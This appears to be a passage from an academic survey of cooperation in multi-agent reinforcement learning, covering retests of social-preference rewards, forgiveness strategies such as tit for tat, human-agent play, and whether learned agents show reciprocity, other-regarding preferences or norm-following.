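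*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model to estimate each entry's social abilities. The organisers had labelled every scenario with the social abilities it required, and the model used seven of these labels, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions. Each entry gets a base chance of success, ρ, and an ability score, θ, for each label. Its expected score in a scenario is the product of seven factors, one for each label. The factor is θ if the scenario requires that ability and ρ if it doesn't.

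Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity score of 0.5. Its expected score is 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 in a scenario that requires none of the abilities, and 0.95⁶ × 0.5 ≈ 0.37 in one that requires only reciprocity.

High-scoring entries had higher base chances of success, so much of their advantage came from scenarios whose labels required no special social ability. Some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and conventions. Forgiveness scores hardly differed between entries, perhaps because few scenarios required it. The reciprocity estimates are inferred from success in scenarios with that label, and an entry could succeed there for some other reason.

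A successor to the contest tests language-model agents in [Concordia](), a simulation in which agents interact through text.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a method for measuring how well an agent finds opportunities for mutual gain in unfamiliar situations. Language models have not solved the older games either. In *OpenSocialJax*, with nearly every model, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning over repeated trials as the others came to rely on them.

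### Do the published results reappear?

Besides trying new partners, researchers can test a result by reimplementing it independently. Guo and colleagues rebuilt nine dilemma games in SocialJax and retested shared rewards and social value orientation, but not inequity aversion. SocialJax can run a billion steps of Coins in under three hours, compared with about 150 hours for one common Melting Pot setup.

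Sharing rewards clearly helped again, but the best weight for others' rewards is less certain. In Cleanup, agents earned 1,780 (± 340) when others' rewards counted half as much as their own, and 1,310 (± 410) when they counted three-quarters as much. These results varied too much between seeds to show which weight is better.

For social value orientation, Guo and colleagues used the same angle penalty as McKee and colleagues and gave every agent the same target:

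| Target angle | Coins | Harvest (open map) | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0°** | 12 | 80 | 0 |
| **45°** | 160 | 68 | 51 |
| **67.5°** | 162 | 238 | 1,060 |
| **90°** | 162 | 255 | 1,411 |

This matches the earlier finding that a target of 45° does little in Harvest or Cleanup, while altruists earn a high total. The retest doesn't measure equality, so it can't confirm that altruists divide the total unevenly. It also favours the altruists, because the researchers chose the strength of the preference at 90° and kept it for the other angles. Even so, altruists in Harvest earned much less than agents with a shared reward, who earned 420. The altruists left more apples on the map, apparently because each held back so that others could eat.

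*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* reproduced inequity aversion's success in Cleanup but not in Harvest, and other retests found failures when agents had unequal rewards or saw only part of the map. Results can also depend on the length of training. In Wei and colleagues' Harvest experiment, inequity-averse and selfish agents both improved quickly, then declined and settled well below their peaks. If training had stopped early, both would have looked about as good as the combination of altruism and fairness that eventually beat them.

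The choice of random seeds can also change a conclusion. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) used a language model to write policies for Cleanup. With identical settings, the poorest agent earned 295 on one set of five seeds and 100 on another, so later runs used 12. Many experiments on reciprocity and fairness used five or fewer.

### What a single mistake can do

Even familiar partners sometimes defect by accident. Suppose A and B have been cooperating and B defects by mistake in round 1. In the table, C is cooperation, D is defection, and A's move is listed first.

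| Round | Tit for tat | Generous tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (B's mistake) | C, D | C, D | C, D |
| 2 | D, C | D, C | D, D |
| 3 | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | C, C |

Two tit-for-tat players now take turns retaliating. With the payoffs used earlier, each alternates between 4 and 0, for an average of 2 instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both players defecting. If mistakes continue, however rarely, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in one-sided defection, so each player's long-run average is still 2.

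Generous tit for tat forgives each defection with some probability g. In the example, A retaliates but B then forgives. One-sided defection lasts 1/g rounds on average, counting the round with the mistake, or three rounds when g = 1/3. But a partner can exploit a strategy that forgives too often. Cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3(1 − g) in the next round, so a patient partner has a reason to cooperate only if g is below 2/3.

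Win-stay, lose-shift defects after any round in which the two moves differed, so after B's mistake both players defect once and then return to cooperation. The rule does poorly against a steady defector because it cooperates every other round, averaging 0.5 when it could have got 1. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 4 and keeps defecting.

Few experiments with learned agents introduce mistakes deliberately, so most of the evidence about their forgiveness comes from how they work:

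- Approximate Markov tit for tat and Reciprocal Q-Augmentation can ignore a small offence, and both return to cooperation after a limited punishment.
- Imitators forgive as the memory of an offence fades.
- Reciprocators should need only one act of retaliation. When A harms B by accident, B's balance falls and A's rises by the same amount. If B then does equal harm to A, both balances return to zero, and neither agent gains a reward for continuing.

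*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) measures a language model's forgiveness by how often it cooperates after its opponent defects. Researchers could use the same rate to measure forgiveness directly in learned agents playing repeated games, but it would only partly capture win-stay, lose-shift, because that strategy's response to a defection also depends on its own last move.

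Melting Pot includes a related problem in Cleanup, where bots alternate between eating and cleaning, spending 250 steps on each. If the bots eat first, an agent that never forgives will treat them as free riders and miss the chance to take turns. Both selfish and reward-sharing A3C agents earned about a quarter less when the bots ate first than when they cleaned first. The apples also start growing later when the bots eat first, so a lack of forgiveness may not be the reason for the lower reward.

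### Human partners

People are a harder test because they bring their own expectations and can change their behaviour during a game. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, paired people with a learning program in repeated two-player games. The program chose among several strategies and could exchange short messages with its partner. With messages, it cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with one another. But the program was designed for small games, and the result doesn't show that deep reinforcement learners would do as well in Harvest or Cleanup.

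In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play Coins with deep reinforcement learning agents. How warm and competent an agent seemed predicted better than the score whether people wanted to play with it again. People who can choose their partners may therefore leave an agent even if it earns them a good return.

### How the methods compare

The last column of this table draws on the experiments where they tested exploitation. "Probably" marks a weakness that follows from the design.

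| Method | What an agent must observe | Most players in one game | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approximate Markov tit for tat** | Partner's actions and rewards; needs a simulator | 2 | A selfish partner, whenever punishment ends |
| **Own-reward rule** | Own rewards; partner's rewards in training | 2 | A partner that cheats slightly or turns selfish late |
| **Reciprocal Q-Augmentation** | Partner's actions | 2 | Probably a partner that defects only occasionally |
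| **Imitators with a niceness network** | Innovator's states and actions | 5 | Probably a steady defector, whose harm comes to look normal |
| **Reciprocators** | Partner's states, actions and rewards | 2 | Several rival learning methods |
| **Shared reward** | Everyone's rewards in training | 16 | Selfish newcomers |
| **Inequity aversion** | Everyone's rewards | 10 | Selfish agents, if it feels only guilt |
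| **Social value orientation** | Everyone's rewards | 10 | Probably selfish agents, if its target is high |
| **Self-referenced preferences** | Others' observations and actions in training | 9 | Probably selfish agents |
| **Social influence reward** | Others' actions, and in some versions their policies | 5 | Probably free riders |
| **Learning to Incentivize Others** | Others' observations, actions and rewards | 3 | Probably agents that take rewards without changing |
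| **Learning-aware agents** | Partner's policy, or its play over many episodes | Mostly 2 | Probably agents that are better at shaping |
| **Random loyalties in training** | Noisy readings of who shares rewards | 5 | Probably steady defectors, to some extent |
| **Partner choice** | Partners' past actions, in most versions | 2, from a larger population | Defectors who have just met a new partner |

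## Do these agents care about others, follow norms, or trade favours?

An agent in Cleanup might clean the river because its neighbours will clean in return, because it loses reward when they have too few apples, or because they punish agents that don't clean. Its behaviour looks the same in all three cases until conditions change. For example, if the neighbours can no longer clean in return, an agent that was trading favours stops cleaning, while one that loses reward when they have too few apples continues. Biologists, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about which of these motives explains human cooperation, and researchers can apply their tests to artificial agents too.

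### Three readings and their tests

Strategic reciprocity means helping because you expect something in return. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that natural selection can favour animals that make sacrifices to help unrelated animals, if they meet often enough for the help to be returned. Game theorists reach a similar conclusion about selfish players in repeated games who care enough about later rounds. One can test for this motive by removing any chance of a return, since someone who helps only for the sake of a return should then stop.

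An other-regarding preference gives weight to the outcomes of others for their own sake. One example is the dislike of inequality that Fehr and Schmidt model. Another is what the economists Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr call strong reciprocity, a willingness to reward cooperators and punish defectors at one's own expense, even with nothing to gain later. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann explain that economists developed models of such preferences because people's behaviour in several laboratory games mostly doesn't fit pure self-interest. In one of these, the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. The game suggests a second test, which is to make the recipient powerless and see whether anyone still gives.

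According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people follow a social norm if they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect the same of them. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* contrasts this with moral norms, which people often treat as unconditional. Changing these expectations tests whether someone's norm-following is conditional. For example, someone who queues only because everybody else does will stop in a place where nobody queues.

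More than one of these explanations can be true of the same animal or agent. Trivers thought that friendship, gratitude and guilt evolved to regulate exchanges of favours, so an animal might feel real gratitude even though gratitude spread because it benefited the animals that felt it. Similarly, a learning agent's policy is distinct from the reward that shaped it. Researchers can therefore run each test with learning switched off, to see what habits the agent has acquired, and again with learning switched on, to see which behaviour the reward supports.

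The innovator that Eccles and colleagues trained was trading favours by the second standard. It cleaned alongside imitators but went back to free-riding when it continued learning without them. Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents also looked strategic, since they exploited naive partners towards the end of a series, when little future interaction remained.

For other agents, the reward formulas imply how the tests should turn out:

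| Agent | Partner it won't meet again | Powerless stranger | Change in what others expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning-aware agent** | Defects | Gives nothing | Adapts only if its return depends on it |
| **Reciprocator** | Repays past help or harm | Gives nothing | Stays the same |
| **Guilty agent** | Shares if it is ahead | Gives | Stays the same |
| **Altruist (target angle of 90°)** | Helps | Gives | Stays the same |

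The Reciprocator receives its extra reward as soon as it repays a partner, so it has a reason to repay even a partner that is about to leave. This reward depends on the agent's balance with the partner multiplied by its effect on that partner. The balance with a stranger is zero, so the agent gets no extra reward for helping or harming one, and in a dictator game with a stranger it would behave like a selfish agent. Its reward includes reciprocity but no general concern for others.

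### Giving and destroying apples

Hughes and colleagues ran the powerless-recipient test on their inequity-averse agents. Two agents were in separate rooms, and only one had a button that affected the other. The episode ended when all the apples were gone.

| Game | Agent with the button | Effect of the button | Who pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictate apples** | Starts with all the apples | Sends its uneaten apples to the other room | Guilty agents |
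| **Give apples** | Starts with twice as many as the other | Adds apples to the other room at no cost | Guilty agents |
| **Take apples** | Starts with half as many as the other | Removes the other's uneaten apples | Envious agents |

Ordinary selfish agents had no reason to press any of the buttons, and they behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed theirs significantly more often, even in Dictate apples, where pressing could only reduce the number of apples they ate. Envious agents destroyed a richer partner's apples and got none of them. Hughes and colleagues compare the giving with human dictator games, in which most people offer between 10% and 50% of the money.

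By the standard that economists apply to people, the guilty agents have an other-regarding preference, because they gave to a recipient who couldn't reward or punish them. But the designers wrote this preference into the reward. The agents give because giving reduces a penalty, so the experiment may show only that the learning algorithm worked.

The objection is right about where the preference came from, but a preference's origin doesn't determine what kind of preference it is. People's concern for others also has causes they didn't choose, including evolution and upbringing. The guilty agent's reward counts the other agent's apples directly, not as a means to more apples later. That fits the definition of an other-regarding preference, although it doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. The objection does weaken the experiment as evidence that learning *produces* concern for others.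 Wang and colleagues' evolved reward networks are better evidence on that question because nobody wrote their preferences by hand, although evolution selected the most successful shared networks by the group's total return.

The three games also can't show whether the guilty agent is kind or just dislikes being ahead. Destroying its own apples would narrow its lead too, but none of the games had an action that did only that.

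The guilty agent's generosity also depends on how much time is left in the episode, because its penalty builds up step by step. This effect is unrelated to repayment. With the guilt weight of 0.05 and the fading trace used earlier, eating one apple while the other agent eats nothing adds a total guilt penalty of 2(1 − 0.975ⁿ) over n steps, which exceeds the apple's value of 1 only when n reaches 28. Near the end of an episode, the agent would therefore gain by eating apples it would have left alone earlier.

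### Why inequity aversion is not reciprocity

In Take apples, the envious agent destroyed the richer agent's apples even though the richer agent had done nothing wrong. It had more apples only because the designers had put more in its room. An agent motivated by reciprocity would have had no grievance, because reciprocity depends on how others have behaved and not, like inequity aversion, on outcomes.

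*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports an experiment in which people played a small version of the Ultimatum Game. A proposer chose between two ways of dividing ten units, and a responder could accept the division or reject it, leaving both with nothing. One option was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and the other varied.

| Proposer's other option (proposer/responder) | Responders who rejected 8/2 | "Niceness" of offering 8/2 |
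|---|---|---|
| **5/5** | 44% | −1.5 |
| **2/8** | 27% | −3 |
| **None (8/2 again)** | 18% | 0 |
| **10/0** | 9% | +1 |

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting 8/2 is worth 2 − 6α to the responder and rejecting it is worth 0. A responder should therefore reject the offer if α is above one third, whatever else the proposer could have offered, so the same people should have rejected it equally often in all four cases. Instead, they rejected it about five times as often when the proposer could have offered an equal split as when the only alternative was to offer nothing.

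Nearly a fifth of responders rejected an 8/2 split even when the proposer had no choice, so some people seem to object to the outcome itself and not only to the proposer's intentions.

Economists have built both ideas into formal models. In Matthew Rabin's model of 1993, a player's kindness depends on what the player could have done:

kindness = (what the partner gets − a fair midpoint) / (the most the partner could get − the least)

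The midpoint lies halfway between the best and worst payoffs the player could give the partner, leaving out wasteful options. A player's utility is then

own payoff + (partner's kindness) × (1 + own kindness)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating has a kindness of 0.5 and defecting has a kindness of −0.5. Against a cooperator, the second part of the formula adds 0.75 for cooperating and 0.25 for defecting. Cooperating gives up one point of payoff, so the player cooperates if a point is worth less than 0.5 on this scale. Against a defector, the second part adds −0.75 for cooperating and −0.25 for defecting, so the player defects. A Rabin player can therefore reciprocate both kindness and harm in a one-round game.

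Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher's 2006 model multiplies the difference between the two players' payoffs by an intention factor, which is lower when the other player had no real choice. This allows for the 18% who rejected an offer that the proposer couldn't avoid making, while still predicting more rejections when a fair offer was available.

Some learned agents come closer to Rabin's view than to Fehr and Schmidt's. The last column of the table gives the niceness measure of Eccles and colleagues, which compares the effect of the other agent's action with that of its average behaviour. The values assume that the proposer picks each option half the time and that the responder accepts. The measure is negative when the proposer passes over an equal split, zero when there is no choice and positive when the alternative was to give nothing. It doesn't match human judgement when the alternative was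 2/8. The offer scores lowest in that case, but people rejected it less often than when the alternative was 5/5, apparently because they don't blame a proposer much for refusing to take the small share.

Rabin's model measures an action against the other options available, whereas the niceness network measures it against what the agent usually does. A proposer who always chose 8/2 over 5/5 would still be unkind in Rabin's model, but the network would eventually rate the offer as neutral.

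Researchers can identify the motive behind a decision by taking away one player's choice. EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a teaching guide, adds two dictator games as controls to separate a proposer's fear of rejection from altruism, and a responder's negative reciprocity from a dislike of inequality.

### Does a shared standard make a norm?

Eccles and colleagues claim that their niceness network, which measures help and harm, also "encodes a social norm" among the imitators. They use the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s definition of a norm as a standard of behaviour that members of a group share.

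The imitators share a standard in one sense. All of them lose reward if their niceness differs from the innovator's, and in a symmetric game their networks should learn similar scores. But each network learns only from its own agent's rewards, so the scores are similar because the agents are in similar positions. No imitator takes account of what the others approve of, and none loses reward when a fellow imitator breaks the standard. If the whole group came to approve of free-riding, an imitator would still match the innovator. The imitators' behaviour is therefore reciprocity based on a shared standard, and it does not meet Bicchieri's test.

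Eccles and colleagues suggest a variation that would come closer, in which several imitators learn in parallel and match one another. They describe this as more like conformity, and think it may better model how people behave in public goods games.

Even conformity may not be enough to count as following a norm. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's proposal, which describes three kinds of normative behaviour: complying, enforcing and commenting on what others do. If compliance through social learning were enough, fruit flies might count as norm-followers. Female flies that watch others mate with males of a certain colour go on to prefer that colour, and the preference spreads as a local tradition. Requiring enforcement as well would exclude the flies, and probably the imitators too.

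### Learning what the group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent built around enforcement. Agents in its games can zap one another with a beam, and all of them learn of every opportunity an agent had to zap another and whether it did. The agents don't need access to one another's rewards or policies.

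Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what it sees. The agent then receives an intrinsic reward when it zaps someone:

- +α if the classifier predicts that the group would disapprove
- −β if it predicts that the group would not

In the main experiments β was twice α. The agent learns to obey the norm because others zap it when it doesn't, and it gets no extra reward for obeying. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second one within 50 steps deducts 10 points and removes the agent for another 25 steps.

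One test game, Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 agents and berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. If growth is proportional to that share, a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mixture. The agents gain by all planting the same colour, but half get double reward from red berries and half from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. An agent turns the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so others can usually spot a free rider.

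Vinitsky and colleagues used 20 random seeds for this game and 10 for a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. In the berry game, the leading colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and the agents earned higher returns than ordinary learners. In Cleanup, the agents settled on one kind of pollution to clean, and their collective return also rose. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and increased in Cleanup, so the gains came from a change in whom the agents zapped rather than from less zapping.

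Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If an ordinary berry is worth 1, agents average 1.5 per berry in a red or green field and 1 in a blue one. An agent that cared about the others' rewards would have no reason to defend blue, but an agent that enforces whatever the group enforces would. The blue groups are therefore some of the best evidence in this literature for norm-following as distinct from kindness.

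The evidence is weaker on whether the agents would follow a change in the norm. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifier from learning after 50 million steps, roughly a ninth of the way through the berry experiments. After that, an agent's standard for what deserves punishment stays fixed even if the group's standard changes. When they let the classifier keep learning in Cleanup, collective return rose early and then fell. They suggest that agents may have punished some cooperators by accident, which trained the classifier to recommend more such punishment, or that the classifier may have forgotten how to judge offences that had become rare.

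Agents that learned only from the zaps they witnessed did better than ordinary learners, but worse than agents with the full public record. The classifier also needs a visible sign of the offence, such as an agent's colour. People may be more flexible. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* explores whether people who watch others punish can learn a general rule and apply it to new kinds of violation.

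A zap both hurts its target and signals disapproval, so these experiments can't show which effect changes behaviour. *Punish and Voice* separated the two in a public goods experiment with people and in a corresponding simulation. Players could punish, send messages about the norm, or do both. Punishment worked better when combined with a message. If learning agents changed their behaviour after a harmless message, that would be stronger evidence that they respond to expectations and not just to harm.

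### Silly rules

Many human norms, such as rules about ties or hairstyles, have no obvious use. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such "silly rules" could help a group learn its useful ones.

The agents foraged for berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous. From 100 steps after an agent ate it, every further berry was worth only 1 point. The delay made the poison hard to identify. Berries were plentiful, so the agents weren't competing for food.

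Groups learned under one of three sets of rules:

- No rules: agents could eat any berry.
- Important rule: eating the poisonous berry was taboo.
- Silly rule: eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and so was eating one harmless berry.

An agent that broke a taboo was marked with a different colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Zapping an unmarked agent took 20 points from the zapper and 35 from the target. Zapping a marked agent also took 35 points from the target but gave the zapper 15, so even a correct punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played in each 1,000-step episode.

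Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With either set of rules they did, and the groups ended up earning more, even after counting the reward lost to punishment. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations under each set of rules. More surprisingly, groups that also had the silly rule earned more than groups with only the important one in the fourth (p = 0.0005), fifth (p = 0.003) and sixth (p = 0.022) periods, although the difference in the sixth isn't significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

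A second taboo helps by giving agents more offenders to practise punishing, since chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skill whichever taboo it has broken. Once agents punish quickly and reliably, others learn more easily which berries to avoid. Populations that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later. This correlation was −0.79 with the important rule alone. When the silly rule was added, it was only −0.39 and not statistically significant.

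Köster and colleagues also put each agent alone in a room with one berry and switched off learning. Agents trained with the silly rule tended to avoid the harmless taboo berry, although nobody was there to punish them. This looks like an internalised norm, but it could equally be a habit, since the agents had no chance to learn that the berry was now safe to eat. A clearer test would let them keep learning alone and measure how long the avoidance lasted.

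While learning, the agents had selfish reasons for everything they did. They avoided taboo berries to escape a fine and punished offenders to collect a bounty. Köster and colleagues fixed the taboos and the bounty in advance, and acknowledge that they haven't shown how either would arise. Their experiment shows how a group of agents can learn to follow existing norms without valuing them.

### Rewards based on moral theories

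A designer can instead make good conduct rewarding in itself. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) tested five kinds of agent whose rewards were modelled on moral theories. The agents saw both players' last moves and learned the value of each action by ordinary Q-learning. Each pair played 100 runs of 10,000 rounds. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 1.

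| Agent | What its reward depends on | Final result with a copy of itself | Final result with a selfish learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | The sum of both payoffs | Cooperation in every run | Exploited in every run |
| **Deontological** | −5 for defecting after the partner cooperated | Cooperation in every run | Exploited in every run |
| **Kindness** | +5 for cooperating | Cooperation in every run | Exploited in every run |
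| **Equality** | How equal the payoffs are, up to 1 | Mutual defection in half the runs | Mutual defection in every run |
| **Equality and kindness** | Half of each | Cooperation in every run | Exploited in every run |

The equality agent protected itself because mutual defection gives both players the same payoff. Mutual cooperation does too, so the agent's reward gave it no direct incentive to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With longer training it slowly became cooperative, and Tennant and colleagues attribute its earlier defection to unfinished learning.

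The deontological agent is exploited even though it is supposed to follow a norm of conditional cooperation. Its rule forbids defecting against a cooperator but doesn't cover how to treat a defector. After the partner defects, both actions earn zero, and the agent can avoid later penalties whichever it chooses. It therefore has no reward-based reason to keep cooperating with a selfish partner, and the result may depend on how the program breaks ties. Tennant and colleagues leave open what would happen if the norm required agents to punish defectors.

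A selfish partner had less of an advantage in other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, selfish or equality agents exploited the four cooperative types in 56–57% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, selfish agents cooperated with those types in more than 55% of runs. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) later found that certain moral agents in mixed populations can steer selfish ones towards cooperation.

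These agents show a commitment that Köster and colleagues' foragers lack. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how much someone values a norm for its own sake by how little their compliance depends on outside rewards. The kindness agent is at one extreme because it ignores the game's payoffs altogether. It also ignores everyone's expectations, so in Bicchieri's terms it is closer to following a moral norm than a social one.

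### Reciprocity and the golden rule

An agent playing tit for tat treats a partner as that partner has treated it, whereas the golden rule is to treat others as you would like them to treat you. Both lead an agent to be kind to a partner who has been kind. After a defection, tit for tat retaliates, while an agent following the golden rule still treats its partner as it would want to be treated in the partner's place. An agent that always follows the golden rule is therefore as easy to exploit as the kindness agent.

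Several of the learned agents put themselves in another agent's position, as the golden rule requires, but they use the result differently. An imitator scores its own behaviour with a network that learned how the innovator's actions affect the imitator. In effect, it estimates how it would fare if another agent treated it the same way. It then practises tit for tat by aiming to be exactly as nice as the innovator has been. An agent using Reciprocal Q-Augmentation also values its partner's position as if it were its own, but its hostile policy uses that estimate to do harm.

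*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* borrows a distinction from psychology between cognitive empathy, which means working out how someone else is doing, and motivational empathy, which means caring enough to help. The hostile policy has only cognitive empathy. The paper's benevolent agents come closest to the golden rule, because they estimate what they would have earned in another agent's place and are rewarded when that estimate rises, whatever the other agent has done to them.

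George Bernard Shaw made the classic objection to the golden rule in 1903, that other people's tastes may differ from one's own. A self-referenced agent might earn 1 from eating an apple while its neighbour loses 1. If the agent gets the neighbour to eat five apples, it will count this as a kindness worth 5, although the neighbour has lost 5. The experiment in which some agents valued apples twice as much as others was a milder case, since all of them still gained from eating apples.

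An agent that reciprocates by imitation would also misjudge a partner with different tastes, so Eccles and colleagues restrict their method to symmetric games. They suggest that indirect reciprocity may suit asymmetric games better.

A common reply to Shaw is to apply the rule at a more general level. People want others to consider their particular tastes, so they should consider other people's tastes too. For an agent, this means learning what the others value. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* suggests that an agent could start with its own reward model and correct it using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers others' rewards from their behaviour. This would work best where agents choose freely, because an agent that cleans the river only to avoid being zapped could appear to enjoy cleaning.
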